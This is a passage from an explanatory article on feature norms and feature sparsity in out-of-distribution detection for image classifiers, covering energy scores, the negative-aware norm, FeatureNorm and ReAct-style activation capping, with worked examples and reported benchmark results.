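# Feature sparsity and feature norms in out-of-distribution detection

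## What are out-of-distribution detection, feature sparsity and feature norm?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if none of them fits. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on CIFAR-10 will assign a picture of an apple to one of those ten classes. A detector added to the network should reject the apple, which is an OOD input, and accept ordinary pictures of birds and trucks, which are in-distribution (ID) inputs. Whether an input is ID or OOD depends on the training classes. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, includes apples, so a detector for a CIFAR-100 network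 should accept the same picture.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the standard tests and metrics for out-of-distribution detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They were concerned that models can fail without warning. For example, a medical model may return a confident diagnosis for a case that should have gone to a doctor.

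Many later detectors use features, the numbers a network computes just before its last layer. Two properties of these features recur in the literature. The feature norm is the length of the feature vector, and it is often larger for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Feature sparsity is the degree to which only a few features are active. Both properties affect the detector's output through a few steps of arithmetic.

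### From image to score

A classifier network has two parts. The first turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector **a**. Each number is an activation, and each position in the list is a unit. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, has 512 units at this point, and the larger ResNet-50 has 2,048. The second part is a linear classifier. In the notation of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, it computes

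**z** = W**a** + **b**,

where W is a matrix of weights with one row per class and **b** is a vector of biases. The entries of **z** are the logits, one for each class, and the largest logit decides the predicted class.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as their detection score. A low score marks the input as OOD. The exponential weakens this score because it grows so fast that a modest lead for one logit becomes a probability close to one. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

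Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits:

S = log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) ),

with K the number of classes. They define energy with a minus sign and then threshold the negative energy, so the working score is S, and a higher value means "more likely ID". S behaves like a softened maximum. It is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, which for ten classes is about 2.3.

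The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score S. Adding 5 to every logit raises S by 5 but leaves every softmax probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while S also depends on their overall level. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, almost no help in telling the images apart, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

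### Thresholds and metrics

To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold and rejects every input that scores at or below it. The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and can be set using ID data alone. FPR95, the false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. It needs no threshold. Suppose three ID images score 11, 9 and 7, and two OOD images score 8 and 4. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. Because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, the digit classifier reached 90% against noise despite its misplaced 91% confidence, as genuine digits mostly scored even higher.

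The same change can affect FPR95 and AUROC by quite different amounts. On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing the softmax score with the energy score, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund simulated three detectors with the same AUROC of 84.68% but FPR95 values ranging from 46% to 63%.

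Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as the "positive" class. Liu and colleagues use ID inputs, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the field's main benchmark, uses OOD inputs. With OOD inputs as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is a different quantity from FPR95 under the other convention. AUROC is the same under both, so it is safer to compare across papers.

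### Norms, and two senses of sparsity

A norm measures the size of a vector. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is the vector's geometric length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the non-zero entries.

The feature vectors (4,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L2 norms are 4 and 2, and their L0 counts are 1 and 4, respectively. Only the first vector is sparse by any reasonable definition.

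Reasonable definitions of sparsity can disagree. A vector is sparse in the strict sense when few of its entries are non-zero, and in the looser sense when a few entries hold most of the total. The vector (3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) is not sparse in the strict sense because all four entries are non-zero, but it is sparse in the looser sense because the first entry holds 99% of the total. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, regard the L0 count (the number of non-zero entries) as unfit for most practical work because a tiny value counts as much as a large one and any noise spoils the result.

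The strict sense has a further problem in neural networks, because exact zeros come mainly from ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and many recent networks no longer apply it at the feature layer. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models. Only two of them guarantee activations without negative values, so counting zeros is of little use for the other eight.

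Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, and one criterion matters a good deal here: multiplying every entry by the same factor should leave the sparsity unchanged. The Hoyer measure passes. It is

(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

for a vector of N entries, and it gives 1 for (4,0,0,0) and 0 for (1,1,1,1). The Gini index, borrowed from the study of wealth inequality, passes too and gives 0.75 and 0. The plain L1 norm fails. It is a popular penalty in training because, unlike the L0 count, it has a useful gradient, but a network can lower it by shrinking all its activations together, without becoming any sparser. An experiment that reports a benefit from an L1 penalty may therefore be reporting an effect of length.

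Conversely, the L2 norm depends partly on sparsity. It equals the L1 norm times the ratio L2/L1, which is one of the sparsity measures in Hurley and Rickard's comparison. A feature vector with a large L2 norm may therefore have a lot of total activity, or a moderate amount concentrated in a few units.

### How length and sparsity reach the score

A toy example is a classifier with four units, two classes and no bias. Class A has the weights (1,1,0,0), so its logit is the sum of the first two activations, and class B has the weights (0,0,1,1).

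| Feature vector | L1 | L2 | Logits (A, B) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0,0,0) | 4 | 4 | 4, 0 | 0.98 | 4.02 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 4 | 2 | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 2.69 |
| (2,0,0,0) | 2 | 2 | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 8 | 4 | 4, 4 | 0.50 | 4.69 |

At an equal L1 norm of 4, the sparse vector has a higher energy score than the even one, 4.02 to 2.69. With these weights the two logits always add up to the L1 norm, and the sum of their exponentials is larger when that total is split unevenly. At an equal L2 norm, the order reverses. The vectors (2,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) both have length 2, but the even one has twice the total activity and scores higher, 2.69 to 2.13. The same happens at length 4. The claim that sparse features raise the energy score is therefore incomplete unless one states which norm is held fixed.

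Length affects the scores more directly. Doubling (1,1,1,1) doubles both logits and raises the energy score from 2.69 to 4.69, but the maximum softmax probability stays at 0.50 because the classes are still tied. When one class has a larger logit, increasing the length also raises the maximum softmax probability, as with the change from (2,0,0,0) to (4,0,0,0).

These scores depend on the classifier's weights. If class A's weights change to (0,1,1,0), neither class uses the first unit any longer. The vector (4,0,0,0) then gives two logits of zero and an energy score of 0.69, while (1,1,1,1) still scores 2.69. A long, sparse vector can therefore add nothing to the score if the classifier gives its active units no weight. In a real network with 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space leave every logit unchanged. In practice, the effect seems mild for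 standard networks. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that the length of the logit vector was roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector in ResNets trained on four common datasets, though the algebra does not guarantee this.

### Redundancy and weight sparsity

Redundancy is overlap in the information that different units carry. If one unit outputs 1, 1, 0, 0 for four images and a second unit outputs the same values, their correlation is 1 and the second adds no information. If the second instead outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, the correlation is zero and the pair distinguishes all four images rather than two groups. Half the outputs are zero in both cases, so the share of active units is the same and only the redundancy differs. Increasing sparsity need not reduce redundancy, or vice versa.

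With hundreds of units, researchers often look at the covariance matrix of the features instead of at single pairs. Ding and colleagues plot its singular values, which measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. Dimensional collapse means that a few directions hold nearly all the variance. Strong redundancy produces this pattern, but so do units that barely respond to anything, so the plot is only indirect evidence of redundancy.

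Weight sparsity, the share of entries in W or in the whole network that are zero, is a different property from feature sparsity. Half the toy classifier's weights are zero for every image, whereas its feature sparsity changed from row to row of the table. Detectors can prune (set to zero) either weights or activations. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison of methods, DICE removes weights from the final layer and ASH removes small activations. DICE removes the same weights for every input, and each removed weight affects only one class. ASH selects activations separately for each image, and removing one affects all classes.

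DICE, ASH, and the softmax and energy scores are all post-hoc methods, meaning they work on an already trained network. Editing activations or weights can change the predicted class, but computing a score alone does not. Training-time methods alter the loss, the data or the architecture so that the network learns features that make detection easier. They offer more freedom but require a training run, and any gain in detection has to be weighed against any loss of accuracy on the original classes.

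### What counts as unfamiliar, and the OpenOOD benchmark

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, where a new category such as a bicycle appears, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but the conditions change, for instance at night. Standard OOD detection is about semantic shift. A classifier trained on dogs should still label a blurry dog correctly, but detectors often flag it as OOD, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that leading methods rely too heavily on covariate shift. The stricter "full-spectrum" test therefore adds corrupted or restyled images of known classes to the in-distribution data.

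Detection is also harder the more the unknown classes resemble the known ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of other everyday objects are near-OOD, and house numbers or close-ups of texture are far-OOD.

For a long time, results from different papers were hard to compare because each paper chose its own datasets. In 2022, *OpenOOD* by Yang, Wang and colleagues evaluated many detectors on the same tests, and version 1.5 of the benchmark followed a year later. Its standard part has four ID datasets, including ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of those classes.

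| ID dataset | Main network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

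MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Places365 contains images of scenes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 additional ImageNet categories, and NINCO contains 5,879 images checked by hand.

The near and far labels mean slightly different things for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed. The near sets for ImageNet are therefore the ones that were hard for detectors in 2023, so those detectors should be expected to do worse on them.

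OpenOOD v1.5 also changes how detectors are tuned. Many detectors have a setting, such as the percentage of activations to prune, and some earlier papers chose it using the same OOD images they tested on. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate OOD validation images whose classes do not appear among the test classes. Tuning still uses some OOD data, which may not be available for a deployed system.

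## Why do familiar inputs often produce larger feature norms?

Image classifiers tend to give shorter feature vectors to inputs from unknown classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a feature layer of only two units so that they could plot every image as a point. When they fed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, these often landed closer to the origin than the digits did. The two groups still overlapped considerably, and most of the unknown characters received a high softmax probability for some digit.

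*DAVIS* (2026), a paper on a post-hoc detector, still starts from the premise that a well-trained network produces larger activation statistics for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Researchers disagree more about the cause of this pattern than about whether it exists.

### The cross-entropy explanation

An early explanation is based on cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For one image, it is minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose the logits are 2 for class A and 0 for class B. If A is correct, the loss is 0.13, and doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the logits and cuts the loss to 0.02. If B is correct, the loss is 2.13. Doubling the length raises it from 2.13 to 4.02, while shrinking the vector to zero lowers it from 2.13 to 0.69. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening the feature vectors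 of images the network classifies correctly and shortening those of images it gets wrong.

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) makes this argument and supports it with a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At the start of training, test images from known and unknown classes had similar feature norms. The norms then grew much more for known classes than for unknown ones. The argument has a gap because the loss acts only on training images. Unknown classes will get small feature norms only if the network processes their images as it does hard training images, which is plausible but not guaranteed by the loss.

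Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) object in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the explanation is not general. Weight decay, a routine part of training, pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. When they trained a network with weight decay, its feature norms fell overall, but ID and OOD inputs remained clearly separated. Growing ID norms therefore cannot be the whole cause. However, the objection does not refute all of the earlier argument, because hard images could still end up with shorter features than easy ones while all the norms shrink.

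### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues propose that the L1 norm of a layer is itself a kind of classifier confidence. Their derivation starts from the logits, which without biases are **z** = W**a**. An earlier layer has a similar formula. For any one input, each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or 0, so all the later layers collapse into a single matrix:

**z** = C**a**,

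where **a** now holds the activations of the chosen layer and C has one row per class. At the last hidden layer, C is simply W. At earlier layers, C changes from input to input, because different inputs switch on different units.

The next step is to replace every entry of C with its sign: +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. Let **b**ₖ be the resulting row for class k. The "hidden classifier" gives class k the logit

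hₖ = **b**ₖ · **a**,

which adds the activations of units that count for the class and subtracts those of units that count against it. The L1 norm adds all of them. With ReLU, where no activation is negative, the difference is

‖**a**‖₁ − hₖ = 2 × (total activation of the units that count against class k).

Therefore, no hidden logit can exceed the L1 norm. If no active unit counts against class k, hₖ equals the norm and is the largest hidden logit.

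Park and colleagues state a stricter condition, sign alignment: in the row of the correct class, every active unit has +1 and every inactive unit has −1. They expect training to bring this about, since it raises the correct logit by turning the feature vector towards that class's row of C, and lowers the others by turning it away from theirs. When alignment is imperfect, they bound the error by

0 ≤ ‖**a**‖₁ − hₖ ≤ ‖**a**‖∞ × ‖sign(**a**) − **b**ₖ‖₁.

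Here ‖**a**‖∞ is the largest absolute activation, and the sign of zero counts as −1. Each unit whose sign disagrees adds 2 to the last factor.

A three-unit example shows both cases. Class A has weights (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and sign row (+1, +1, −1). Class B has weights (−0.7, 0.1, 0.6) and sign row (−1, +1, +1).

| Activations | Ordinary logits (A, B) | Hidden logits (A, B) | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
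| (3, 1, 0) | 2.9, −2.0 | 4, −2 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 2 | 4 |

The activations (3, 1, 0) match class A's signs exactly, so the norm equals the largest hidden logit. The activations (1, 1, 2) match neither class's signs, so the largest hidden logit is only 2, and the error of 2 is within the bound of 4. The two inputs have the same norm even though the hidden classifier is half as confident about the second.

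Low hidden confidence therefore makes an OOD input's norm small only if the input's activations are also not concentrated on units that lower the favoured class's score. Park and colleagues address this by requiring the OOD confidence to be "sufficiently small", and they rely on earlier theoretical work for the claim that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs.

A test of this account used a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and less uncertain, their signs came closer to the activation patterns, and the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit narrowed. The sign mismatch and the gap did not always change together. The algebra allows this because an inactive unit with a mismatched sign adds nothing to the gap.

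### Does the network need meaningful labels?

The derivation does not depend on what the classes mean, so Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of labels and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer as the detection score. In the table, "augmented copies" are altered versions of the same image, which are standard in training without human labels.

| Labels | Separates OOD from training images? | Separates OOD from new ID images? |
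|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, with augmented copies | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| A single class for everything | No | No |

The most informative example is the network trained with random labels. It had no meaningful categories to learn, yet its norms still separated its training images from OOD images. The norm seems to be larger for whatever the network has learned to tell apart. This extends to new ID images only if images with the same label have something in common.

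These experiments are also further evidence against the simple cross-entropy explanation. The networks scaled their final output vectors to unit length before computing the logits, so merely lengthening the features would not have reduced the loss, apart from any effect of biases. The feature norms still separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

Park and colleagues link the result to activation entropy, which measures how evenly a unit divides its time between on and off. If a share p of ID images activates the unit, its entropy is

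−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

A unit's entropy is zero if it is always on or always off, 0.33 if it is on for 10% of images, and at its maximum of 0.69 if it is on for half of them. With several classes, a unit should switch on for the classes it supports and off for the others, so its entropy should be high. With one class, all images can share the same pattern, so the entropy should be low.

The entropy rose during training in the four networks with more than one class, but not in the single-class network. In those four, the norm also detected OOD inputs better when the average entropy was higher. Park and colleagues measured entropy and detection performance at every pass through the training data, so part of the correlation may exist simply because both rise as training proceeds.

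Activation entropy is measured for one unit over many images, while sparsity is measured over many units for one image, so high entropy does not mean high sparsity. If every unit had the maximum entropy, each would be active for half of the images, and the average image would activate half of the units.

### Counting the inactive units

The hidden classifier can become more confident in class k when units that count for the class become more active or when units that count against it switch off. The L1 norm captures only the increase in activity. A score based on this norm alone therefore ignores the evidence from inactive units, even when the network recognises an image partly by keeping many units inactive.

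Park and colleagues found that ID images activated fewer units than OOD images in their ResNet-18, so ID features were sparser in the strict sense, though only moderately. The reciprocals of the counts lie between about 0.004 and 0.0065, which corresponds to roughly 150 to 250 active units out of 512. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether ID activation is also more concentrated.

To use the silent units, Park and colleagues define the negative-aware norm (NAN):

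NAN = ‖**a**‖₁ / ‖**a**‖₀.

The negative-aware norm divides by the number of active units, so with ReLU it is the average activation of those units. Suppose an ID input gives (3, 3, 0, 0) and an OOD input gives (2, 2, 2, 2). The OOD input has the larger L1 norm (8 versus 6), but the ID input has the larger negative-aware norm (3 versus 2), which is the correct ranking. Doubling all activations still doubles the negative-aware norm, so it reflects magnitude as well as sparsity.

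The main ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. NAN averaged an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 31.6% over four OOD datasets, against 90.4% and 39.6% for the energy score on the same network. NAN did worse on Textures, with an AUROC of 88.1%, while a method based on distance to clusters of training features reached 97.0%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence classifiers can show on far-OOD inputs.

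On CIFAR-10, NAN reached 95.0%, below the 95.5% of a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training features. Dividing that distance by NAN raised the result to 95.8%. NAN needs no class labels, and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without them, it reached 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

The benefit of counting inactive units depends heavily on which layer is used. Many of these networks had a projection head, a small extra network on top of the usual features, and NAN used the activations inside it. The next table compares the plain L1 norm and NAN on networks with and without this head.

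| ID dataset and network | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with projection head | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with projection head | 58.0% | 92.3% |

On the ordinary networks, dividing by the number of active units made almost no difference to detection or made it slightly worse. A likely reason is average pooling. The usual feature layer of a ResNet averages each unit over all positions in the image, so an activation is exactly zero only if the unit was zero at every position. Units inside the projection head can be zero more easily. In the ImageNet network with a head, the L1 norm alone was only slightly better than chance, and nearly all of the detection came from the number of active units.

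### Choosing the layer

Park and colleagues found that deeper layers of their ResNet-18 separated ID from OOD inputs better, so they used the last hidden layer. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured norms after each block, a group of layers that works as a unit. They found, however, that in several networks trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images strongly activated the last block but not the one before it.

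Yu and colleagues' score, FeatureNorm, uses the activations before pooling, when each channel is still a grid of values covering the image. It sets negative values to zero, computes the L2 norm of each channel's grid, and averages these norms over the channels. To choose a network block without OOD data, they cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling keeps much of the local detail but destroys the object. For each block, they divided each original image's FeatureNorm by that of its shuffled copy and averaged the ratios. They then selected the block with the highest average.

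| ID dataset and network | Selected block | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Second to last | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Second to last | 28.7% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Third to last | 46.5% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Second to last | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Last | 53.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | Last | 61.6% | 35.6% |

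FeatureNorm beat the energy score on all six networks, though not every other method. On ResNet-50, ReAct, which caps large activations, reached 31.4%.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of OOD images. For ResNet-18, FeatureNorm cut the FPR95 on house numbers from 30.5% to 7.1%, but raised it on photographs of places from 43.7% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. House numbers are simple images and produce small norms in every block but the last. Complex OOD images can produce larger norms than ID images in the early blocks, which respond to edges. A small norm may therefore partly indicate a simple image, which doesn't help detect OOD images that are as complex as the ID ones.

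Yu and colleagues also separated the effect of length from that of direction. They replaced the last block's norm with the selected block's and computed the usual scores. For ResNet-18, the FPR95 of the energy score fell from 29.7% to 17.6%. The last block had evidently lost information about familiarity that the norm still held one block earlier.

They suspect batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data. In a ResNet block it comes after the convolution, where it can enlarge the response to OOD images before the block adds its result to its input. Moving it ahead of the convolution reduced FeatureNorm's average FPR95 on ResNet-18 from 25.7% to 21.0%. The change helped most with complex images but made detection of textures worse, raising FPR95 from 31.2% to 36.9%.

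### Why unfamiliar features stay near one point

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation that does not involve the signs of weights. In a newly initialised network, the features of all images lie close together. Training then moves the features of the training images apart. Each update also moves the features of other images, by an amount that depends on their similarity to the training images. Writing F(x) for the features of input x, the movement over training time t is

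dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) **g**ₘ.

The sum runs over the training images xₘ, and **g**ₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ. The matrix Θ(x, xₘ) measures how much weight changes that alter the features of xₘ also alter those of x. If Θ is small for every training image, F(x) stays near its starting point. This would explain why OOD features gather around one centre, which Huang and colleagues call the Feature Space Singularity.

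One detector measures the distance from a feature vector to a centre, estimated by averaging the features of random noise images. If the centre is the origin, this distance is the L2 norm. Otherwise, the distance and the norm can rank inputs differently. Suppose the centre is (3, 0), an OOD input gives (3, 1) and an ID input gives (0, 3). The OOD input has the larger norm, 3.2 against 3.0, but it is only 1 from the centre, while the ID input is 4.2 away. On this view, a norm detector works when the centre happens to lie near the origin.

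The distance detector reached an AUROC of 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability. On a large face dataset, with lower-quality video captures as the OOD inputs, the figures were 86.7% and 60.0%. The distance accounts for only part of these results, because Huang and colleagues also combined distances from several layers, slightly altered each test image to sharpen the contrast, and tuned the combination on 1,000 images from each ID and OOD dataset. A deployed detector could rarely be tuned this way.

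In a trained network, each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to a limited set of directions and weakly to the rest, and training inputs mostly lie along the strong directions. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated images or added noise, and found that as the distortion grew, a smaller share of each feature vector lay along those directions, especially in later layers. Each layer therefore lost more of the signal, and the norm shrank. The biases then largely determined the output, and predictions drifted towards a constant.

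Kang and colleagues measured this in a small network trained on digits and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The distorted images still belonged to the training classes, so the experiment concerns covariate shift, and extending the result to new classes requires a further inference. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors in general respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. The work on training dynamics and weight directions fits this hypothesis. If they are right, an unknown object with many familiar parts should produce a large norm and escape detection. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that relying on familiarity alone ignores useful information. Small weights in the final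 layer suppress some features that do not help distinguish the known classes but could help recognise unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after multiplication by the final layer's weights, and removing either set reduced its performance.

### How far does sign alignment explain large networks?

Park and colleagues' account centres on an inequality that holds for any network of the kind they analyse, in which the L1 norm is never below the largest hidden logit. Whether the two are close has to be tested empirically, and the direct evidence comes from small networks. Exact alignment would require all images of a class to activate the same units. Park and colleagues also assume that the hidden logit of every wrong class is negative, so for each wrong class, more than half of an image's total activation must fall on units that count against it. This seems more plausible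 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, where an image of one dog breed should activate many units that also count for similar breeds.

The paper's results suggest that the norm and the largest hidden logit are not exactly equal, even on CIFAR-10. If they were equal for every input, they would detect OOD inputs equally well, but on ResNet-18 with a projection head, the hidden logit reached an average AUROC of 94.2% and the L1 norm 92.4%. On the ImageNet network with a head, the norm fell to 58.0% while the energy score reached 90.4%. The energy score comes from a separately trained final layer, so this comparison does not test the theorem directly, but it shows that a large network can contain enough information to detect OOD inputs even when its L1 norm captures very little of it.

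Sign alignment is therefore best read as explaining when a norm can stand in for confidence. It does not explain why confidence should be low on unfamiliar inputs, and the work on training dynamics and weight directions is more useful for that question. None of these accounts implies that ID inputs must have larger norms, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports models that violate the assumption behind the negative-aware norm.

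## Why can removing weights or capping activations help?

A class's logit sums contributions from every unit, including units that have little to do with that class. Suppose a class depends on 20 of 512 units and has a weight of 0.02 on each of the other 492. If an unfamiliar image drives those 492 units to an average activation of 0.5, they add 4.92 to the logit, although none of them is real evidence for the class. That is more than the 4.08 difference between the energy scores of the CIFAR-10 image and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example.

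Three post-hoc methods published between 2021 and 2024 are designed to limit such contributions. ReAct caps large activations, DICE removes weights from the final layer, and Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning removes both weights and whole units. All three normally use the energy score and change only its inputs. In the original tests on ImageNet, they cut the energy score's FPR95 by 24 to 33 percentage points. The explanations for these gains are less well supported than the gains themselves.

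### Capping extreme activations

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) measured the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same for all units on ID images but varied widely on plant photographs from iNaturalist, where a few units had very high averages. Three other OOD datasets gave the same pattern.

Part of the contrast may come from averaging the ID activations over 1,000 classes, which evens out differences between units that respond to different classes. The iNaturalist images, however, are all plants. Averages over a single ID class might also be uneven.

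ReAct replaces every activation a with

min(a, c)

and computes the logits from the result. The cap c is a percentile of the activations on ID data, so a cap at the 90th percentile changes about a tenth of them. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile by testing detection on images of random noise, without using real OOD photographs. The table gives their ImageNet results, with FPR95 averaged over the four OOD datasets.

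| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Capping only the top 1% of activations produced about half of the best improvement, which supports the idea that a few extreme values cause much of the difficulty in detecting OOD images. Lowering the cap further eventually removes too much information about ID images as well. A system can avoid losing classification accuracy by using the capped activations to decide whether to accept an image and the original ones to classify it.

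The gains varied a lot between datasets. On ImageNet, the FPR95 for plants fell from 55.7% to 20.4%, but for textures only from 53.7% to 47.3%. With ResNet-18, the average FPR95 fell from 71.9% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.6% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10. For one of the six CIFAR-10 test sets, cropped photographs of scenes, the FPR95 rose from 10.2% to 17.0%. In the ImageNet network, capping the output of any of the first three groups of blocks, instead of the last, made detection worse than using no cap.

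These results were strong for 2021, but they have not held everywhere. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that on two older types of network, ReAct worsened the average result of every score it modified.

### Does batch normalisation cause the extremes?

Sun and colleagues suggest that the extreme values come from batch normalisation, which Yu and colleagues also suspected of enlarging the response to OOD images. For a value x inside the network, it computes

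γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β,

where γ and β are learned constants, and the mean and standard deviation come from the training data. Suppose a unit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images. If OOD images give it an average value of 3, the normalised average is 4 (with γ = 1 and β = 0). With a mean computed from the OOD images themselves, it would be 0.

In an experiment based on this idea, Sun and colleagues recomputed the statistics on a batch of OOD images. The extreme averages disappeared. The AUROC for plants rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct, and the AUROC for textures rose from 86.0% to 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for ReAct.

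This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Normalising a batch with its own statistics pushes the units' average activations towards standard values, whatever the images contain. The procedure also treats ID and OOD images differently, so it requires knowing in advance what the detector is supposed to find out. Sun and colleagues therefore describe it as an unrealistic upper bound.

Batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in ImageNet networks trained with weight normalisation or group normalisation, neither of which relies on such stored averages. ReAct reduced FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation and from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation.

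### Why should a cap lower OOD logits more?

The theoretical argument for ReAct starts from assumed distributions. Sun and colleagues model an ID activation as a draw from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, with negative values replaced by zero. For OOD activations they use a lopsided bell curve, in which a negative parameter ε stretches the right-hand tail. The cap then lowers the average activation by

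(1 − ε)² σ φ(t) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), with t = (c − μ) / ((1 − ε)σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of t. Setting ε to zero gives the ID case. The reduction grows as the tail gets longer or the spread gets wider, so the cap removes more from OOD activations than from ID activations with the same centre.

The condition about the centre is important. The next table puts some illustrative numbers into the formulas, with a cap of 1.

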